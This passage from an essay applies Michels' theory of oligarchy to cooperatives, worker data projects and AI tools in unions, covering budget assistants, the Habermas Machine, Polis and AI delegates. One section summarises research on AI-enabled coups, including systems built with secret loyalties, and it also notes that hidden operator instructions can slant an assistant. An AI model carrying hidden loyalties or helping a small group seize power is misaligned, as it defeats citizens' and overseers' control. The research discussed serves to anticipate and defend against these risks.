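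Christiaens points out that Michels considered worker cooperatives the best school of self-management, because the members share a trade and so know enough to judge how the firm is run. This advantage is smaller when software runs part of the firm. Couriers know a lot about hills and traffic, but that does not help them find a mistake in the code. The developers can become indispensable in the way Michels described, even if they never want to lead anyone.

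The Drivers Cooperative launched a ride-hailing app in New York in 2021. Each driver had one share and one vote. The cooperative planned to take a commission of about 15%, well below what Uber and Lyft often kept, and said that drivers would earn 8% to 10% more per trip. Thousands of drivers joined, but the cooperative struggled to attract enough passengers and came to depend heavily on contract work, such as trips for disabled people. The client largely determines the price and pick-up time of those trips, so the members may have few pay and dispatch rules left to decide, even though they own the app.

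Cooperatives in general have a fairly good record of staying democratic. In a review by Christine Unterrainer and colleagues, which Christiaens cites, only 9.5% of democratic firms definitively became hierarchical, while 63.5% resisted or recovered. But ordinary cooperatives do not need software to assign every job, and there is hardly any systematic evidence on how often members of platform cooperatives have read, challenged or changed a dispatch or pay rule. The argument that these members control their algorithms rests mostly on their legal right to do so.

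### Workers who collect their own data

Workers who do not own the app can still build their own records. In 2020 the American delivery company Shipt replaced a simple pay formula, based on the size of the order, with an algorithm it did not explain. Some of its shoppers suspected a pay cut. Dana Calacci, a researcher at MIT, worked with them on a calculator they could use by text message. A shopper sent screenshots of her pay receipts, and the program extracted the figures and showed her how her pay had changed.

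More than 200 workers sent in over 5,600 screenshots. About 40% of those on the new system were earning at least 10% less than the old formula would have paid them, while the rest earned about the same or slightly more. People who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part, so the share among all Shipt workers may have been lower. The results still explained why shoppers had disagreed about whether pay had fallen. The shoppers used the findings in protests and in the press, but Shipt kept the new system.

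A later tool, described in *FairFare* (2025), had more effect. A drivers' union in Colorado used the software to work out how much of each passenger's fare the ride-hailing companies kept. Forty-five drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips over eighteen months. Organisers said the figures helped to shape and pass a 2024 state law requiring companies to disclose more about pay. They are not neutral judges of their own campaign, and the study cannot show whether the law would have passed without the figures.

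British drivers have used data protection law to get their records from Uber. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, in a project with drivers and union organisers. The combined records showed changes that no single driver could have established from their own receipts. After Uber introduced variable pricing, drivers' pay fell, the company's share of fares rose, and drivers spent more time waiting for work.

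These projects let workers collect records, but the researchers and organisers who run a tool usually see the whole dataset first and choose what to calculate. A union that adopts such a tool should decide early whether ordinary members can also query the data.

Members could also use the method on their own organisations. Anyone can look up a party's Facebook advertisements in a public archive, where researchers found that the Dutch Christian Democrats had run forty versions of one advertisement in 2021. A campaign group's email tests normally leave no public record, but if a few hundred supporters forwarded their emails to a shared inbox, they could see which campaigns the staff had tested on other people and then dropped.

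## Language models as advisers, mediators and staff

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. Anyone with a phone can now use one to get much of the knowledge of law, accounts and procedure that made Michels' leaders indispensable. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the prospect of an AI "expert on tap" for people making a decision together. Wider access to expertise should make leaders easier to replace.

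### A bus driver reads the budget

Suppose a bus driver named Maria receives her union's 200-page draft budget ten days before the union's congress. Reading it at three minutes a page would take her ten hours. She gives a language model the draft, last year's budget and the rule book, and asks what has changed.

According to the model, spending on lawyers and consultants rises 60%, from £400,000 to £640,000, while training for workplace representatives is cut by £150,000. Maria wants the training money back. Under the rule book, an amendment must leave total spending unchanged, have the support of two branches and arrive a week before the congress. She uses the model to draft a sentence that moves £150,000 from consultants to training. Its output also includes a warning that the chair may try to pass a milder amendment first. Maria checks the figures against the budget, because models make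 mistakes, and then phones a friend in another branch.

With a language model's help, a member can work through the budget in an evening. In 1910 she would have had to ask the treasurer, who wrote it. A newly elected treasurer could use the same help to learn the job, so members would have less reason to keep an incumbent they distrust.

Leaders know some things that are not in any document, such as which employer usually gives way at the last minute. Members also have to want the work. Nobody at the Athens café wanted to take over the pricing, and although a model could do the sums, somebody would still have to care about the answer.

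Easy drafting also creates a new bottleneck. If 2% of a 10,000-member union do what Maria did, the congress receives 200 amendments. At ten minutes each, debating them would take more than 33 hours, so a committee has to merge or reject most of them, and the committee gains the power that Maria hoped to win. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes a similar danger for public agencies. It adds that officials often treat a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about the subject, which makes little sense once anyone can produce one in a minute.

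### Documents and instructions

Maria's model could read only the documents she had. The budget gave a total for consultants, but the contracts and invoices stayed at headquarters. A language model could have helped the car workers' monitor read the union's 128,000 documents, but it could not have helped obtain them.

A language model helps members much more when records are already open. It could search Wikipedia's public logs, for example, to find an administrator who keeps blocking the same critics. This makes open records more valuable to members, but it may also give leaders a stronger reason to keep records closed.

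Leaders could also offer members an official assistant. Whoever runs it writes its standing instructions, which members normally do not see. Under one set of instructions, it might write "Legal spending rises to protect members." Under another, it might write "Legal spending rises by 60%, and the budget does not list the cases this will fund." Both are accurate, but only the second would prompt Maria to write an amendment.

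The people who run the assistant may also be able to read the questions. If 300 members ask about the general secretary's pay in one week, headquarters learns of a possible challenge before those members learn about one another. A union could reduce both problems by publishing the instructions, keeping the questions private and letting members download the documents for use with a model they choose. The company that built that model would still have influenced its answers, but members could compare two companies' models.

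### Leaders who need fewer people

Staff and volunteers can restrain leaders by refusing to work. Wikipedia's editors were able to stop a trial of AI summaries in 2025 partly because the Wikimedia Foundation could not replace its volunteer editors. Leaders who can replace staff and volunteers with AI need the consent of fewer people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing power illegally has always required many helpers, and a coup can fail if soldiers or officials refuse to take part. AI could do these people's work. A head of state might have AI systems built to be loyal to one person, or a developer might build in a secret loyalty that remains when other institutions adopt the system. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable systems.

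The argument rests on four assumptions: AI will outperform the best human experts at work that matters for taking power, including military planning, cyberattacks and administration; institutions will let AI do this work; the systems will obey; and opponents will have nothing comparable. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He argues that elites have accepted public education and democratic reforms partly because they depended on other people's labour, and that they might reverse these reforms if AI and robots ended that dependence. He presents this as an extreme and possibly unlikely outcome.

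One reply is that designers can build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, along with audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems, so their forecast depends on whether such measures are adopted. Another reply is that officials, besides obeying orders, settle conflicts between aims that their leaders never ranked. AI staff would have to either constantly ask for instructions or make political choices that nobody had authorised. This makes a smooth takeover less likely, but it would not help citizens much if the leader was satisfied with the AI's choices.

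The argument is weaker for a union or party than for a state. A general secretary could replace the researchers, the press office and the volunteers who phone members, much as forecasting software replaced some of what plant managers knew. But a strike still requires members to stop work, and an election still requires votes. (An employer who replaces the members with AI weakens the whole union, leaders included.)

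The activists in the middle of Michels' pyramid therefore lose most. Leaders could bypass them and write to each ordinary member, as the Italian deputies bypassed their party in 1906 by appealing to the voters. However, a party with twelve employees has fewer jobs to protect, so it may be less cautious than the one Michels described.

### The Habermas Machine

A model can also draft a position for a whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four steps:

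- Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
- One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predictions as if counting votes in an election.
- Members ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
- The system revised the statement, and members ranked the new versions.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's bigger advantage was speed, as it took seconds rather than several minutes.

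The effect on minorities was mixed. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and by the researchers' measure, the first statements gave that view a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after members criticised the statements. But members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Groups also became less divided, as the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points. That lead did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Discussions in which the human mediator won showed a similar shift, so mediation itself may matter more than who does it.

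The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. Still, a party leader would have a strong incentive to control a procedure that can move opinion by 12 percentage points in an hour-long session.

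The organisers of these experiments held nearly all the power over information, because they chose the questions and their system collected every opinion. Members answered privately and never spoke to one another, which protects shy people from social pressure but also keeps members from organising. In Perret and colleagues' simulation, leaders could get away with more when their followers were isolated. A union would avoid much of this danger if it used such a system to prepare a debate rather than to replace one.

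### The counting rule

Whoever chooses the counting rule also has power. Suppose five members of the allotment society would rate two statements from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), as follows.

| Statement | Ann | Bill | Cara | Dev | Eve | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the large plots now | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Halve each large plot when its tenant leaves | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |

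Four of the five prefer to halve the plots now, and that statement also has the higher average, but a rule that protects the least satisfied member would choose the other one. An earlier version of the machine was tried with both averaging and counting only the most dissatisfied person. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a rule between these extremes that lets a minority block the statements it dislikes most, roughly in proportion to its size. Any of these rules is defensible, but members should choose one before they know which statement it will favour.

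The 2024 experiments used small groups. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest reaching 1,000 people by dividing them among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge the statements in clusters of ten, and then merge the ten results. Members could inspect the text at every level, which would be much easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

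But seating would matter a lot. If 100 of the 1,000 people share an unusual view and are seated by chance one to a table, their view may get half a sentence in each statement and disappear when the statements are next merged. If they all sit together, they fill ten tables and write one of the last ten statements.

Critics also object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the designers' technical choices reflect a view of what discussion is for. Tessler and colleagues had already addressed the objection to agreement, arguing that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is reasonable for a citizens' assembly, but union members considering a strike need a decision, and a statement that everyone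 can accept may postpone it.

People may also be less willing to join a discussion run by an AI, according to research covered in the review *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). A less intrusive design uses AI only for preparation, so members keep the power to address one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment with 1,173 people, some participants thought through a policy with a chatbot before discussing it directly with two others.

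### Maps of opinion

Polis, an older tool, shows participants where they disagree. They write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. It then looks for statements that all the groups support. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to help decide how to regulate Uber.

Suppose 1,000 people fall into one group of 800 and another of 200. Statement A has the support of 90% of the large group but only 10% of the small one, or 74% overall. Statement B has 70% support in both groups. A simple count puts A first. Polis can instead multiply the groups' shares, which gives A a score of 0.09 and B a score of 0.49. This method favours proposals that have support across groups, but it gives a member of the small group more influence than a member of the large one.

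Polis participants write most of the statements, so they hold more of the fourth power than they would in an ordinary survey. Organisers still choose the opening statements and can remove others. The German left-wing movement Aufstehen used Polis with more than 30,000 people in 2018, but the movement faded after its best-known founder, Sahra Wagenknecht, stepped back in spring 2019. A map of opinion can show supporters what they agree on, but they also need a way to act on that agreement without the founder.

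### What summaries leave out

Polis handles short statements better than long arguments, so organisations increasingly use language models to summarise what people write. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested eighteen models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had another 4,500 people rate summaries of them. They then used the ratings to train a small program that estimates how well a summary represents a particular opinion.

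The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. All the models represented those who said yes less well than those who said no. On tariffs the gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale. On an open question about how AI changes life it was about 0.02, or less than 0.2 of a point. When the researchers instead assigned people to the "minority" at random, the gap almost disappeared.

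These gaps are small on average, and the scoring program's results matched human ratings only moderately well. Some people who felt they were in a minority also wrote vague answers, which are hard for anyone to summarise. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But every tested model was biased in the same direction, so a union could not remove the bias just by switching between them.

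An average can also hide the most important omission. The political scientist Daniel Berliner argues that language models are good at sorting public comments into common themes but bad at noticing the rare comment that contains something new. If 2,000 hospital workers write about pay and one cleaner writes that a fire exit is locked, even a good summary of the common themes will leave out the fire exit.

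*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which studies debates in the European Parliament, distinguishes between leaving speakers out and misreporting them. Readers of a summary cannot easily detect either error, but the speakers can. An organisation could send each member the sentence meant to cover her comment, or tell her that no sentence does.

### AI inside organisations

Some organisations have begun to use these tools for their own decisions. Team Mirai, a party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in Japan in 2025, put its manifesto online and let the public discuss it with a chatbot, which turned their suggestions into draft amendments that anyone could read. This is close to Maria's case, except that the party set up the chatbot and its own team decided which amendments to accept.

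In unions, much of the argument is about AI at work. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement that gives health workers a say in their employer's decisions about AI. But Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that some union leaders who embrace the technology face resistance from the rank and file. Members who distrust their leaders' enthusiasm for AI may be just as wary of an official union assistant.

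AI delegates would go beyond advising people and deliberate or vote on their behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators save time for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. Most holders in token-voted projects never vote, and the foundation behind the NEAR blockchain has announced plans for AI delegates that learn a holder's preferences and vote accordingly.

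Such delegates would remove the time constraint Michels described, since a million of them could "meet" every night. Each would serve one member, so none would become a super-voter like those in the German Pirate Party. But if most of them ran on the same model, the company behind it could influence thousands of votes by changing one setting. The delegates might also influence one another. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can magnify their biases or even overturn their individual preferences, and that the effect changes unpredictably with the size of the group. Testing a delegate on its own may therefore not show how well it would represent Maria when it interacts with many others.

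### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, comparable to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. All of these reduce a lot of detail to something simple enough to act on. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a census category sums up a household. A language model does the same with text, and like the others it loses some detail.

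When information is sorted into categories, who benefits depends on which details are lost. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The historian William Cronon describes how the owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to reach a better grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Similarly, a union official who knows how a language model sorts members' comments could word a survey so that complaints about pay end up under "workplace culture".

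On this view, leaders can use a language model to produce the kind of summary report that Michels' leaders gave their members. Members can equally use one to summarise their leaders' records, which party members in 1910 had no practical way to do. The technology doesn't determine which use becomes more common, just as the printing press didn't determine who would edit the party newspaper.

The comparison also suggests that central control will be less complete than leaders hope. If headquarters judges branches by AI summaries of their reports, branch secretaries will learn to write reports that produce favourable summaries, just as officials have long tailored the statistics they are judged by.

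It fits AI delegates less well, because a price or a census table does not vote on anyone's behalf. A member who lets an AI vote for her has delegated the decision as well as some of the reading. She can dismiss the AI more easily than any party official, but only if she finds out how it has been voting.
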